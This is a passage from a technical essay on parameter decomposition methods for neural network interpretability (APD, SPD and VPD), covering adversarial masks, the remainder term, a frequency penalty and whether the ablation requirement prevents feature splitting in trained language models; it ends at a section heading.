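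SPD's results still depended on its settings. When the penalty on causal importance was too strong, SPD split the rank-50 mechanism into roughly one subcomponent per function, and many of these also had low causal importance for other functions. The reconstruction error was also high, which was a sign that something was wrong. SPD could handle networks that spread the functions over two or three layers, including a three-layer network with 102 functions and 51 neurons that was too deep for APD, but the results for these networks varied with the random starting point.

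*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) extended SPD to small transformers. Decomposing a whole language model required further changes to the losses.

### Adversarial masks

Random masks mostly test ordinary combinations of subcomponents, so a decomposition can pass that test and still fail badly on rare combinations. Suppose 100 supposedly unnecessary subcomponents each change the same output score by 0.1, with half raising it and half lowering it, so that their effects cancel out. Random masks typically change the score by about 0.3, but a mask that keeps the 50 subcomponents that raise it and removes the rest changes it by 5.

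Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random masks alone, an optimiser could find permitted masks that made a language model's output worse than random. VPD, short for adversarial parameter decomposition, deliberately looks for such masks. The interpretability company Goodfire published the method in May 2026, in the paper that states the four aims.

In VPD, an optimiser adjusts the numbers r in small steps to increase the reconstruction loss, keeping them between 0 and 1. These changes don't affect a subcomponent with a causal importance of 1. In the example with three subcomponents, the most damaging choice is r = 0 for feature 1, which lowers that output to 0.9. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and causal importances to reduce the loss.

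Finding the worst masks from scratch for every batch would be slow, so the optimiser takes three steps per batch and carries its values of r over to the next. This could leave it stuck with weak masks, so the search starts afresh and runs for more steps when a finished decomposition is evaluated. VPD also keeps the random masks, because they prevent training from stalling early on and from neglecting ordinary cases.

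For a language model, the output is a probability for every possible next token. VPD measures the change in these probabilities with the KL divergence,

D = Σ P log(P/Q)

where P is the original model's probability for a token, Q is the masked model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that the original model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and everything else a total of 0.1. If masking lowers the 0.9 to 0.8 and leaves the proportions among the other tokens unchanged, the divergence is about 0.04. If it lowers the 0.9 to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. The reconstruction loss is the average divergence over the training text.

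### The remainder

Training never makes the subcomponents add up exactly to the original matrix. VPD therefore treats whatever is missing as one more part, the remainder Δ, so that

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

holds exactly. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, write the masked matrix in the corresponding form:

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ

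VPD fixes the causal importance of the remainder at 0, so the remainder's mask can take any value from 0 to 1. The output should be the same whether the remainder is present, absent or partly present. Without this rule, the subcomponents could produce the right outputs in a different way from the original network, while the remainder made up the difference between their weights and the real ones. The remainder can also have a high rank, which would let it hold complicated computations, so a separate loss keeps it small.

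### The frequency penalty

A rank-one subcomponent can still combine two unrelated mechanisms, because two mechanisms in the same matrix sometimes add up to a matrix of rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where one subcomponent seemed to do two jobs, depending on whether its reading was strongly positive or strongly negative. The penalty on causal importance does not favor separating the two jobs. If each job is necessary on 63 tokens in a batch, and never on the same token, the total is 126 whether one subcomponent does both jobs or two subcomponents do one each.

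VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses. Let s_c be the sum of gᵖ for subcomponent c over all the tokens in a batch, and let N be the number of tokens. The original penalty is the sum of all the s_c divided by N, and the frequency penalty is

(1/N) Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c)

When causal importances are exactly 0 or 1, s_c is the number of tokens on which the subcomponent is necessary. Before division by N, the penalty for the combined subcomponent is 126 × log₂ 127, or about 881. The penalty for two separate subcomponents is 2 × 63 × log₂ 64, which is 756, so separating the jobs now gives a lower penalty.

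The team chose this formula largely by trial and error, and they are not confident that it is the best choice. They justify the logarithm theoretically by arguing that small errors in a frequently used subcomponent affect more outputs, so describing it accurately enough takes more digits. The formula also rewards splitting any subcomponent into parts that the network needs on different inputs, so the other losses have to prevent splits that don't correspond to separate parts of the weights.

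### The complete method

VPD's total loss is a weighted sum of five terms. The weights below are those Bushnaq and colleagues used for a small four-layer language model.

| Loss term | What it penalises | Purpose | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in output under the most damaging masks found | Any set with the necessary parts suffices | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in output under random masks | Any set with the necessary parts suffices | 0.5 |
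| Importance minimality | High causal importances | Few parts are necessary | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are necessary on many tokens | Each part is simple | 0.0001 |
| Remainder size | Large entries in Δ | The parts sum to the weights | 10,000,000 |

The last weight is so large because the average squared entry of the remainder is tiny, about 0.0000024 by the end of training. The exact value of this weight matters little, but the weight on importance minimality has to be chosen much more carefully. If it is too low, too many subcomponents stay active, and if it is too high, the decomposition no longer reproduces the outputs.

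The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At the start, a causal importance of 0.5 adds a quarter as much to the penalty as a causal importance of 1, so training can easily try intermediate values. By the end, it adds about three quarters as much, so intermediate values reduce the penalty less, and the penalty comes closer to counting the active subcomponents.

VPD also corrected a fault in how SPD computed its masks. SPD let masks fall slightly below 0 to keep the training signal from disappearing, but a negative mask reverses the sign of a subcomponent, which the definition of ablation doesn't allow. VPD prevented negative masks, and this eliminated most of the false splitting that SPD had shown under a strong penalty.

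VPD replaces the separate predictors of causal importance with one large transformer. It takes in the activations before every weight matrix in the network and can attend to the whole text, including later tokens. Its dimensions imply more than 500 million weights, whereas the language model has about 28 million outside its token embeddings. An encoder this powerful would be a serious concern in an SAE, but VPD's predictor has less opportunity to perform the network's computation itself, because it only sets the lower limit of each mask. The random and adversarial masks then vary above that limit, which keeps the output from depending on an exact pattern of ablations, provided the search for damaging masks is good enough.

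Later methods have changed what the subcomponents must explain. Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the mechanisms that a network uses on chosen inputs, such as code for styling web pages, and leave everything else in the remainder. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) drops the ablation losses and uses a sparse dictionary of activations to select the active subcomponents. In tests on single matrices from two larger language models, these subcomponents were easier to interpret than VPD's. But the method has no obvious protection against splitting, because it selects subcomponents with a sparse dictionary and doesn't require the unused ones to be removable in any combination.

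## Why ablation in any combination should rule out splitting

Researchers give two reasons why parameter decomposition should not split features the way a sparse dictionary does. The parts must add up to the network's weights, and the parts the network doesn't need on an input must be removable in any combination. Papers often treat these as one reason, but parts that have nothing to do with the network can quite easily add up to its weights, so most of the protection against splitting has to come from the ablation requirement.

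### The sum argument

Suppose a network stores the time of day as an angle in a plane, like the hand of a 24-hour clock, and one layer computes the time three hours later. The layer only needs to rotate the plane by 45 degrees, which takes a two-by-two matrix. The blog post *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* uses this example to compare the method with a transcoder. A transcoder would need a latent for each time of day, paired with the time three hours later. Making the transcoder larger would keep improving its accuracy, because it could divide the day more finely, as with the ring of months. But the rotation has rank two, so two rank-one matrices are enough to represent it exactly for every time of day.

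Braun and colleagues made the general argument in January 2025, using the example of a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix of rank d. A transcoder can always become sparser or more accurate by adding latents, because nothing ties its latents to the layer's weights. APD's components have to sum to those weights, so Braun and colleagues expected a single d-dimensional component to give the lowest loss. They also pointed out that splitting lengthens any description of how layers connect. Two neighbouring dictionaries with 1,000 latents each have up to a million connections between them, and with 10,000 latents each they have up to 100 million, though the matrix between them hasn't changed.

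The sum requirement prevents one kind of splitting. If a decomposition replaces a part with two copies, the copies have to divide its weights between them, so the network needs both wherever it needed the original. Bushnaq and colleagues contrast this with an SAE whose penalty adds up squared strengths. Replacing a latent of strength 1 with two of strength ½ lowers that penalty from 1 to ½. In SPD, each copy would have a causal importance of 1, so the penalty would double.

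However, the sum argument holds only if the parts in use must add up to the total by themselves. A decomposition can contain parts that are never used, and those can hold whatever weights are left over.

### Parts that add up but explain nothing

Braun and colleagues describe this loophole themselves. Suppose a network can translate, add numbers and write code. Someone trains a separate expert network of the same shape for each task, without looking at the original network's weights, and uses these experts as the first three parts. The last part is the original weights minus the sum of the experts, so the four parts add up exactly to the original. On any input, a single expert is enough to match the original's performance. The last part is never active, so a penalty on the complexity of active parts doesn't count it. But the experts may work completely differently from the network they are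 supposed to explain.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the extreme case, a lookup table. Each training input gets its own low-rank part, which reproduces the network's output on that input and has a causal importance of 1 on that input and 0 on all others. One more part, which no input needs, again corrects the total. A million training inputs would give a million and one parts, with perfect reconstruction and one active part per input. This is the weight-space version of a dictionary with one latent per data point, and it would be just as useless on new text.

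Both constructions pass because the two checks cover only two settings of the network. Adding up the parts tests it with every part present, and the sparse run tests it with every unneeded part removed. Braun and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter definition of an inactive part. Starting with every part present, the output should stay the same throughout as the masks of the unneeded parts are lowered to 0, in any order and at any speed, without any mask being raised again. This covers every combination of full and partial ablations, and if there are k unneeded parts, full ablations alone give 2ᵏ combinations.

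Neither construction meets this requirement. Switching on the arithmetic expert alongside the translation expert produces a network whose weights are the sum of two unrelated networks' weights, and there is no reason to expect that network to translate anything. The APD paper already included the definition, but APD's training only used gradients to estimate whether it held.

### Eight parts for a map that needs two

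*Making sense of parameter space decomposition* sketches a false decomposition of the identity map on a plane, with the parts arranged in a circle. The identity map returns every activation unchanged, so it is simple enough to check by hand, and working through the decomposition with numbers shows which ablations expose the problem.

Eight lines pass through the origin of a plane, 22.5 degrees apart. For each line, with v a unit vector along it, the part vvᵀ projects an activation onto that line. An activation on the line is unchanged. An activation between two lines is at most 11.25 degrees from the nearer one, so that line's part returns it with an error of at most 20% of its length. If only the nearest line's part is marked as necessary, the decomposition reconstructs every activation fairly well with an L0 of 1. The correct decomposition has two parts, both necessary on almost every input,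 so sparsity favours the false eight-part decomposition.

The eight lines form four perpendicular pairs, and the two parts in each pair add up to the identity I. The total is therefore

Σ vvᵀ = 4I

which is four times too large. Shrinking every part to a quarter of its size would correct the total, but an activation on one of the lines would then need seven of the eight parts, all except the perpendicular one. This is the case that the sum argument handles well. The way round it is to keep the parts at full size and add a remainder of −3I that is never marked as necessary.

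Now take an activation x on one of the lines, and keep its own part fully on throughout.

| The other seven parts | The remainder | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | x |
| Fully on | Fully on | x |
| Half on | Half on | x |
| Fully on | Off | 4x |
| Half on | Off | 2.5x |
| Off | Fully on | −2x |

The sparse run and the complete sum both give the right output. So does every setting in between that scales all the unneeded parts by the same amount, because the 3x from the other seven parts cancels the −3x from the remainder. Only uneven combinations give a wrong output, and almost all of them do. Of the 256 ways to keep or remove the seven parts and the remainder completely, only four give the right output.

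The false decomposition also fails under random masks. Its average output over many draws is exactly x, but SPD measures the error of each draw separately. If x has length one, the average squared error is 1, no better than always returning zero. Adding lines increases the error. With 32 lines, the nearest part alone is accurate to within 5%, but the average squared error under random masks rises to 20. A transcoder gains from this kind of refinement because its training never switches on latents that its encoder left off.

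Bushnaq and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why VPD should not split features. If a mechanism fills a two-dimensional space and the decomposition cuts the mechanism into many narrow parts, the masks will switch on some parts marked as unneeded, and the output will be too large and point the wrong way.

The result holds for linear maps in general. Removing one part uvᵀ from the complete matrix changes the output by (v·x)u. If nothing later in the network hides the change, the part is removable only when x is perpendicular to v, and in a plane those activations lie on a single line. So if activations point in every direction, the network needs every non-zero part on nearly every input, whether the matrix is split into two parts or eight. A matrix of rank d can't be the sum of fewer than d rank-one parts, so the decomposition that needs the fewest parts per input has exactly d.

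This fits the toy experiments with SPD, where the number of subcomponents for an identity matrix matched its rank in two and ten dimensions. Those experiments used both the sum requirement and random ablation, so they can't show which one produced the match. APD, which used the sum requirement without training on combinations of ablations, did split one matrix into too many components, but a poor choice of k may explain that.

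A nonlinear function after the matrix allows more parts than the rank, as with the three parts of the matrix for features at 120 degrees, but this doesn't mean the parts can be divided further. Suppose a decomposition splits the part for feature 1 into one copy for strong occurrences and another for weak ones. Each copy has to work alone, so each needs the full weights, and a leftover part has to subtract the extra copy. When the feature is present with strength 1, one copy gives the correct reading of 1. Adding the other copy can raise the reading to 2, adding the leftover part instead can lower it to 0, and the ReLU corrects neither error.

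In an online discussion of SPD, one of its authors gave a looser limit for networks with nonlinear functions. Superposition can give a network more features than dimensions, but the network can't have more circuits acting on those features than it has weights. A single matrix can have millions of weights, so in practice the main restriction on the number of circuits has to come from the ablation requirement.

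Without the two requirements, the approaches differ little. Cao and colleagues treat a transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition, which they can do because their definition requires neither an exact sum nor free ablation. They tried adding the corresponding losses to their method, found mixed or negative effects, and left the losses out. This suggests that the requirements may have drawbacks, though they mainly compared how readable and editable the parts were, not whether the parts split.

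### How far the rule determines the parts

The argument about the identity map depends on activations pointing in every direction. Suppose instead that they lie only on two perpendicular axes. The matrix can then be split into two parts, one for each axis. On a horizontal activation, the vertical part produces nothing, so ablating it by any amount is harmless, and the same is true of the horizontal part on a vertical activation. The decomposition passes the test with one active part per input. The matrix is still the identity, but its two parts now look like separate mechanisms rather than the single rank-two mechanism they would form if activations pointed in every direction.

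A third such part is impossible because it would have to output zero on the activations that the other two parts handle, and in a plane only the zero vector is perpendicular to two different lines. The rule therefore lets a linear map split into at most as many parts as its rank. Where the divisions fall depends partly on the inputs.

The two lines don't have to be perpendicular, and this allows something very like feature absorption. Take the direction p for "starts with S" and the perpendicular direction q for "short", and suppose that the activation is always either p or p + q. The natural division of the identity is into ppᵀ and qqᵀ, which needs both parts for the word "short". But the following two parts also add up to the identity, with no remainder:

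p(p − q)ᵀ + (p + q)qᵀ = ppᵀ + qqᵀ

On the activation p, the part on the left gives p and the other gives zero. On p + q, the part on the left gives zero and the other gives p + q. Each activation needs only one part, so the other can be ablated by any amount. The penalty on causal importance is therefore lower with a merged part for "short" that also carries the first letter, as the SAE's penalty was. This advantage depends on the two features having equal strengths, because both divisions usually need two parts when the strengths vary independently. Even so, the calculation suggests that preventing an endless supply of narrow parts is easier than recovering the network's own general and specific features.

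Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed experimentally that the inputs matter. When they decomposed the toy model with the two-dimensional identity matrix while targeting only one of its five features, they found a single part that returned that feature's direction. When they targeted three features, they recovered the complete rank-two matrix. In a four-layer language model, they targeted two short prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and found 77 subcomponents, whereas the full decomposition of the same model uses 1,708 on the same inputs. They attribute the gap to subcomponents merging when they always occur together in such a narrow set of inputs, and they advise choosing target data that will separate the mechanisms of interest at the desired level of detail. The choice of data therefore partly determines how finely a targeted decomposition splits mechanisms, much as the number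 of latents affects how finely an SAE splits features.

When activations fill the plane, many pairs of parts are equally good, as with the identity matrix, where SPD found one such pair. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect such parts to differ from run to run, since only their sum describes the network. Similarly, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that VPD would struggle to separate several whole circuits in one layer if the network used all of them on every token.

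In the discussion of SPD, a commenter objected to leaving a linear map whole, arguing that if five features pass through an identity matrix, the informative description is five maps, one for each feature. The SPD side replied that if the network applies the same linear map to the whole space, splitting it into five would not be desirable. They disagree about whether a decomposition should describe what passes through a matrix or what the matrix does. If it should describe what the matrix does, the reply seems right, and the five features aren't lost, since SPD found a part for each of them in the neighbouring matrix. The commenter's practical worry is harder to dismiss. The matrix that writes an MLP's output back to the residual stream has no nonlinear function directly after it, so SPD may reveal little about it beyond its rank. The SPD author expected this matrix to often act as one linear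 map anyway, because reading out each circuit separately would add a lot of noise.

Redundancy is another limit of the ablation rule. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small transformer with two attention layers to copy a token. They randomly dropped each layer's output 40% of the time, always keeping at least one, so each layer learned to copy the token alone. Their decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents. The rule permits this because removing one copy never changes the output as long as the other is marked as necessary.

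VPD's frequency penalty could even split the tokens between redundant copies, because it is lower when each copy is necessary on half of the tokens than when one copy is necessary on all of them. The copies would then appear specialized for different text, although the network runs both on all of it. Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD avoids splitting in principle as well as in practice, but the principle does not seem to rule out splitting for redundant mechanisms.

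### Merging explanations of single inputs

The ablation rule also has a use beyond preventing splitting. Suppose the network needs a set of parts A on one input, x₁, and a set B on another, x₂. Build a network from both sets and remove everything else. On x₁, the additional parts from B are unneeded, and leaving them in is one of the combinations that the rule covers. So

f(x₁ | A ∪ B) ≈ f(x₁ | A)

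where f is the network's output with the listed parts, and the same holds for x₂ and B. Bushnaq and colleagues see this as a central promise of the method. Researchers could explain individual inputs, combine the results into an account of a narrow behaviour such as closing brackets, and go on to broader ones.

The false decomposition of the identity shows what happens without the rule. An activation along the horizontal line, (1, 0), and another along the line at 45 degrees each need only their own part. When both parts are present, the horizontal activation comes back as (1.5, 0.5), which is 58% too long and 18 degrees off in direction. The activation at 45 degrees also comes back wrong, even though each part alone was correct for its own input. With the three features at 120 degrees, merging works because the ReLU sets the extra part's negative value to zero.

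Vigouroux and Sharkey did something close to a large merge when they decomposed the four-layer model's handling of CSS, the language for styling web pages. About 90 subcomponents were necessary at a time, and 1,638 were necessary somewhere in the CSS data. They built a model from those 1,638 alone and ran it on code and text in various languages. Its predictions had a KL divergence from the original model's of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on everything else. The merged parts retain much of what the model does with CSS, but the match is far from exact, because a divergence of 0.6 is more than it takes to lower a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.5.

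They also checked whether separate explanations fit together by decomposing the model once for each of the two import prompts and once for both. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 18 matched only the numpy decomposition, 19 matched only the pandas one, 32 seemed to serve both prompts, and eight had no strong match. The ablation rule doesn't guarantee that separate training runs will agree, so 69 matches out of 77 is encouraging. But the two prompts are nearly identical, and combining explanations of very different inputs would be a harder test.

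## Whether parameter decomposition avoids splitting in a trained language model

Nobody knows the right number of parts for a trained language model, so researchers can't check a decomposition against a known answer, as they can with the identity map. But they can repeat the test that exposed splitting in sparse dictionaries, by giving the method more parts and seeing whether it uses them. Bushnaq and colleagues did this with VPD in 2026.

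### The capacity experiment

VPD decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained for the study on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. It used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, with an average of 205 active at each token position, or eight or nine per matrix. The number used ranged from 848 in the second layer to 3,709 in the first, although each layer had 9,728 available.

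For the capacity experiment, the team repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents, a range of 19,456 to 155,648. They counted a subcomponent as alive if it activated at least once per million tokens. In all four runs, between 6,500 and 7,000 were alive, which is about a third of the subcomponents in the smallest run and 4% of those in the largest. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. By contrast, when the dictionaries of transcoders and cross-layer transcoders for the same model grew eightfold, from about 4,000 latents to 32,000, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion.

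The figure of 9,972 uses another definition of alive, a mean causal importance above one in a million. Causal importance can't exceed 1, so a subcomponent that passes this test must have a causal importance above zero at least once per million tokens on average. Counting every subcomponent that fires this often should give at least 9,972, well above the 7,000 in the capacity experiment. That experiment probably ignored weak firings or left out some matrices, since the transcoders cover only the MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that tiny, meaningless firings make it hard to choose a cutoff. The comparison between the four runs still holds if all of them used the same rule, but neither 7,000 nor 9,972 is a count of the model's mechanisms.

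The results also don't show what VPD does when subcomponents are scarce, because even the smallest run had about twice as many as the main decomposition used. With fewer subcomponents, VPD might merge several mechanisms into one broad part, then separate them as more become available. That would look like ordinary splitting until the count levels off, much as Peng and colleagues expect of sparse dictionaries.

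### Matching parts between runs

The count could stay steady even if each run divided the weights differently, so the team also compared directions. For each live latent or subcomponent in one run, they looked for counterparts in a larger run whose output direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with its own. More than one counterpart suggests splitting. In the 4,000-latent transcoder, 57.0% of latents had more than one counterpart in the 32,000-latent version, while only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one in the largest. Thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 gave similar results.

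The 57.0% is good evidence that the transcoders were splitting old latents as well as learning new ones. The 2.7% is harder to interpret, because a subcomponent with no counterpart also counts as unsplit, and separate VPD runs don't resemble each other closely. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD from five different random starting points, the average similarity between a subcomponent and its closest counterpart in another run was only 0.48 for output directions and 0.52 for input directions. If runs of different sizes differ as much as this, many subcomponents will not have even one match that reaches the threshold of 0.5, let alone two. The share of subcomponents with exactly one counterpart would be more informative.

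Some disagreement between runs is harmless, as it was for the two pieces of the identity matrix. Grouping the pieces into full components should remove this kind of disagreement, but the average similarity between grouped components was still 0.32. Transcoders trained in the usual way, on each layer's activations, reached 0.81. Those trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, reached 0.44, so the training objective may explain much of the difference. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures, and say that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions.

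### How much of the model the subcomponents capture

The steady count would mean less if the decomposition left out much of what the model does, because the missing behaviour might need more parts. The table gives the model's prediction loss on text it had not seen, with the remainder removed and the subcomponents masked in various ways. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

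| Masks | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| On wherever causal importance is above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| On wherever causal importance is above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Causal importance used as the mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| On wherever causal importance is above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

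Together, the subcomponents almost reproduce the model. With only the necessary ones active, the loss is 2.94, equivalent to choosing among about 19 equally likely tokens, compared with about 15 for the original model. The recovered compute looks much worse because loss falls slowly late in training, but it is still respectable for the field. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents recovered 10% of the compute, although the comparison assumes that both models used their training compute about equally well.

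The missing part matters for the question of splitting, though, because much of what a model learns late in training is probably rare and specific, and one would expect to find it in narrow subcomponents. A more accurate decomposition might need more of these subcomponents. This decomposition also meets the ablation requirement only partly, since deliberately chosen masks can still ruin the output.

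Whether VPD outperforms transcoders depends on how the transcoders are trained. With the usual transcoder objectives, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder at the same sparsity, by all three of the team's ways of counting active parts. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, which gives it an advantage when the test measures that output. The team therefore retrained the transcoders on the final output too, and VPD's lead disappeared. With all four MLPs replaced and each transcoder taking the original model's activations as input, transcoders with 16 active latents per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

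The loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 when each of these retrained transcoders read activations that the earlier replacements had already altered. Transcoders trained under this second arrangement did badly under the first. VPD's loss increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in both arrangements, and also when the team replaced one MLP at a time. VPD is not the most accurate method in every setting, but its accuracy varies much less between settings, as one would hope of a method whose parts come from the model's own weights.

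The training objective may also explain some of the gap between 57.0% and 2.7%, with the ablation requirement responsible for the rest. The transcoders in the matching test were trained on each layer's activations. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small found that SAEs trained only to preserve the network's output used fewer latents at a time than SAEs trained on activations, and that their latents were less tightly clustered.

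### Whether the penalties set the level of detail

The steady count shows that VPD leaves extra capacity unused, but it doesn't show that only one division of the weights is possible, because several other settings affect how finely VPD divides them. One is the frequency penalty, which is meant to break up subcomponents that the network needs on many tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting this penalty's coefficient too low tends to produce fewer subcomponents, which respond to more unrelated things.

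The formula gives an idea of how strong this effect is. In the main run, the frequency penalty had half the weight of the penalty on causal importance. If the basic charge for one necessary subcomponent on one token is 1, a subcomponent that is necessary on s tokens in a batch costs

1 + ½ log₂(1 + s)

each time the network needs it. For 1,023 tokens, that is 6. If two subcomponents can share those tokens equally, the cost per use falls to about 5.5, and with four it falls to about 5. Doubling the weight of the penalty doubles these savings.

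The ablation requirement should block any split that the weights don't support. But as the earlier example of "starts with S" and "short" showed, several divisions of one matrix can pass this test, and the penalties then determine which one training favors. The saving also nearly vanishes for subcomponents that are necessary less than about once per batch. Batches were 32,768 tokens, so the batch size could affect the decomposition's level of detail.

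Bushnaq and colleagues say that the number of live subcomponents behaved the same way in every model they decomposed, including toy models and a two-layer model of simple stories, "despite extensive hyperparameter sweeps". This is reassuring about capacity, but they don't report how the count changes with the strength of the frequency penalty. That would show whether the penalty has replaced capacity as the adjustable setting that controls the count.

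In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues saw false splitting in the toy network with 50 neurons when they strengthened the penalty on causal importance, not when they gave SPD more subcomponents. The 2026 paper attributes most of it to a mathematical error in SPD, which allowed negative masks whenever causal importance fell below zero. If causal importance fell to −0.2, for example, the random mask would range from −0.2 to 1 and average 0.4 instead of 0.5. Surplus subcomponents would then disturb the output less on average, which weakens the test meant to expose them. The false splitting is therefore no longer strong evidence against the approach, though a little of it may have remained after the correction.

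The finished VPD decomposition also has some parts that look too broad and others that look too narrow. One attention subcomponent in the third layer is active inside angled brackets and on chat messages, especially at line breaks. The two may be related, since chat logs often put user names in angled brackets. In the same layer, six subcomponents of a single MLP matrix respond mainly to the first character of an emoticon. They could be six mechanisms, one mechanism of rank six, or a split, and we can't tell which by counting live subcomponents.

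Grouping the subcomponents might, but it brings back a choice about detail. The team's grouping method has a setting α, which controls how much it penalises large groups. Take two equally common subcomponents, and let q be the probability that one is necessary when the other is. With k groups in total, the method gains by merging the pair if

α < q/(1 − q) × ½ log₂ k

With 10,000 groups, setting α to 1 merges pairs that coincide more than about 13% of the time, while setting it to 10 raises that threshold to about 60%. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they mostly analysed single subcomponents. Anyone who wants a list of whole mechanisms still has to choose a level of detail. But unlike dictionary size, α only changes how the subcomponents are grouped, so researchers can vary it without retraining the decomposition.

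### Decompositions of selected behaviour

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, from November 2025, applied an extended version of SPD to a two-layer transformer trained on a simple copying task. A marker token appears twice in each sequence, and at the second appearance the model must predict the token that followed the first one. In the expected solution, the first layer labels the token after the marker, and the second layer finds that token and copies it.

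The decomposition recovered this circuit with one subcomponent in each of five attention matrices and 11 in the sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token. The vocabulary had 128 tokens, so it makes sense that rank one was not enough there. But Christensen and Riggs report no runs with other capacities, so 11 may not be a property of the network. The decomposed model reproduced the outputs almost perfectly, but its first-layer attention pattern differed noticeably from the original.

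They then decomposed GPT-2 Small on two sentences, about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active subcomponents, including two in the first MLP specific to Bryant's name and one specific to Woods's. Suppressing either athlete's directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely in his sentence and had little effect on the other. After the golf edit, the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. These results are good evidence that the directions matter for the two facts, but weak evidence about how GPT-2 divides its knowledge of athletes, because two sentences leave most of the weights unconstrained.

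Vigouroux and Sharkey addressed that weakness in July 2026 with a targeted method that trains on the chosen inputs and general text together. They applied it to a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside the embeddings, using two prompts that import numpy and pandas, which programmers conventionally complete with "np" and "pd". Some of the 248 subcomponents in the decomposition were specific to one prompt, and removing them erased that completion with almost no effect on other text. When Vigouroux and Sharkey trained on the two prompts alone, removing any of the resulting subcomponents strongly affected other text.

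They also swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, one pair in an attention matrix and the other in an MLP. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its predictions barely changed on most other tokens. The subcomponents were never trained to work under such swaps, so this is strong evidence that the model's weights store the two associations in separable parts.

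Their decomposition of how the four-layer model handles CSS took about 7% of the computation used for the full VPD decomposition. One subcomponent is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. This case is much closer to the original puzzle of the latents for "the" in machine learning and "the" in abstract algebra. Removing the subcomponent harms only the CSS predictions, which shows that the CSS part is separable in the weights. The dictionary alone could not show this for the latents.

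However, two training choices favor subcomponents specific to CSS. The penalty on causal importance is twice as strong on general text, and the remainder is always fully on there, so it can handle indentation in other languages. If the model has one general mechanism for indentation and a separate signal for CSS, training might combine them into a CSS-specific part, just as it can merge "starts with S" into the part for "short". Decomposing the model on all text with equal penalties would be a fairer test of whether CSS indentation is a unit.

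### Larger models

Neither project varied the number of subcomponents in a language model, so neither replicates the capacity experiment. Cao and colleagues have tried VPD on larger models than any other outside group, decomposing one matrix each from GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They also kept the number of subcomponents fixed, at between 24,576 and 36,864 per matrix. Their results raise the more basic question of whether VPD finds meaningful parts in such models at all.

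A language model judge had to pick the odd one out of five passages, four that activated a subcomponent and one that did not. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With VPD, the judge succeeded 37% of the time on GPT-2 Small, 20% on Gemma and 22% on Qwen, compared with 68%, 62% and 57% with the group's own method. The VPD subcomponents in Gemma also overlapped heavily. For an average pair, 44% of the tokens that activated either subcomponent activated both. Ignoring low causal importances helped little on the two larger models, although in the four-layer model it had brought VPD roughly level with ordinary transcoders on a similar test.

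These poor results don't show that VPD splits features. Cao and colleagues were testing a rival method, and VPD's coefficients and learning rates need a lot of adjustment for each new model. They also decomposed single matrices in deep networks, where VPD has to learn from distant effects on the final output. Adding a loss at the matrix itself raised the judge's success slightly, to 25% on Gemma and 24% on Qwen. Until somebody obtains a good decomposition of a larger model, a steady count there would be weak evidence that VPD avoids splitting, because a failed decomposition can also leave capacity unused.

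### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive test needs a language model whose parts are already known. The small model that Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina built for testing transcoders is a good candidate, because the output matrix of each MLP divides naturally into 8,192 rank-one parts, one for each neuron. A neuron that is off contributes nothing, so its part should pass the ablation test.

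Researchers could decompose that matrix with 4,000 to 64,000 subcomponents, at several strengths of the frequency penalty and from several random starting points. They would compare the input and output directions with the known parts, and count how many parts had no match, one match or several. They would also need a control that uses the same losses but always removes the unneeded subcomponents all at once, so that only the ablation requirement differs.

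If VPD recovers the same known parts across a wide range of frequency penalties, while the control keeps adding parts as capacity grows, the ablation requirement prevents splitting and the division into parts reflects the network's own structure. If the number of parts instead rises steadily with the frequency penalty at the same reconstruction error, the penalty determines how finely the network is divided, as dictionary size does in an SAE. If the control also levels off, something other than the ablation requirement must explain the steady count in the four-layer model.

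## Whether a network's mechanisms add up to its weights

APD, SPD and VPD all assume that a network's mechanisms are vectors of weights that add up to the weights of the whole network. Researchers call this assumption weight linearity. If it is false, a method that relies on it could pass every test for splitting and still miss the network's real mechanisms. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher who helped develop APD, thinks the assumption is unusual and is unsure whether it holds in realistic networks.

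### Three parts that add up to too much

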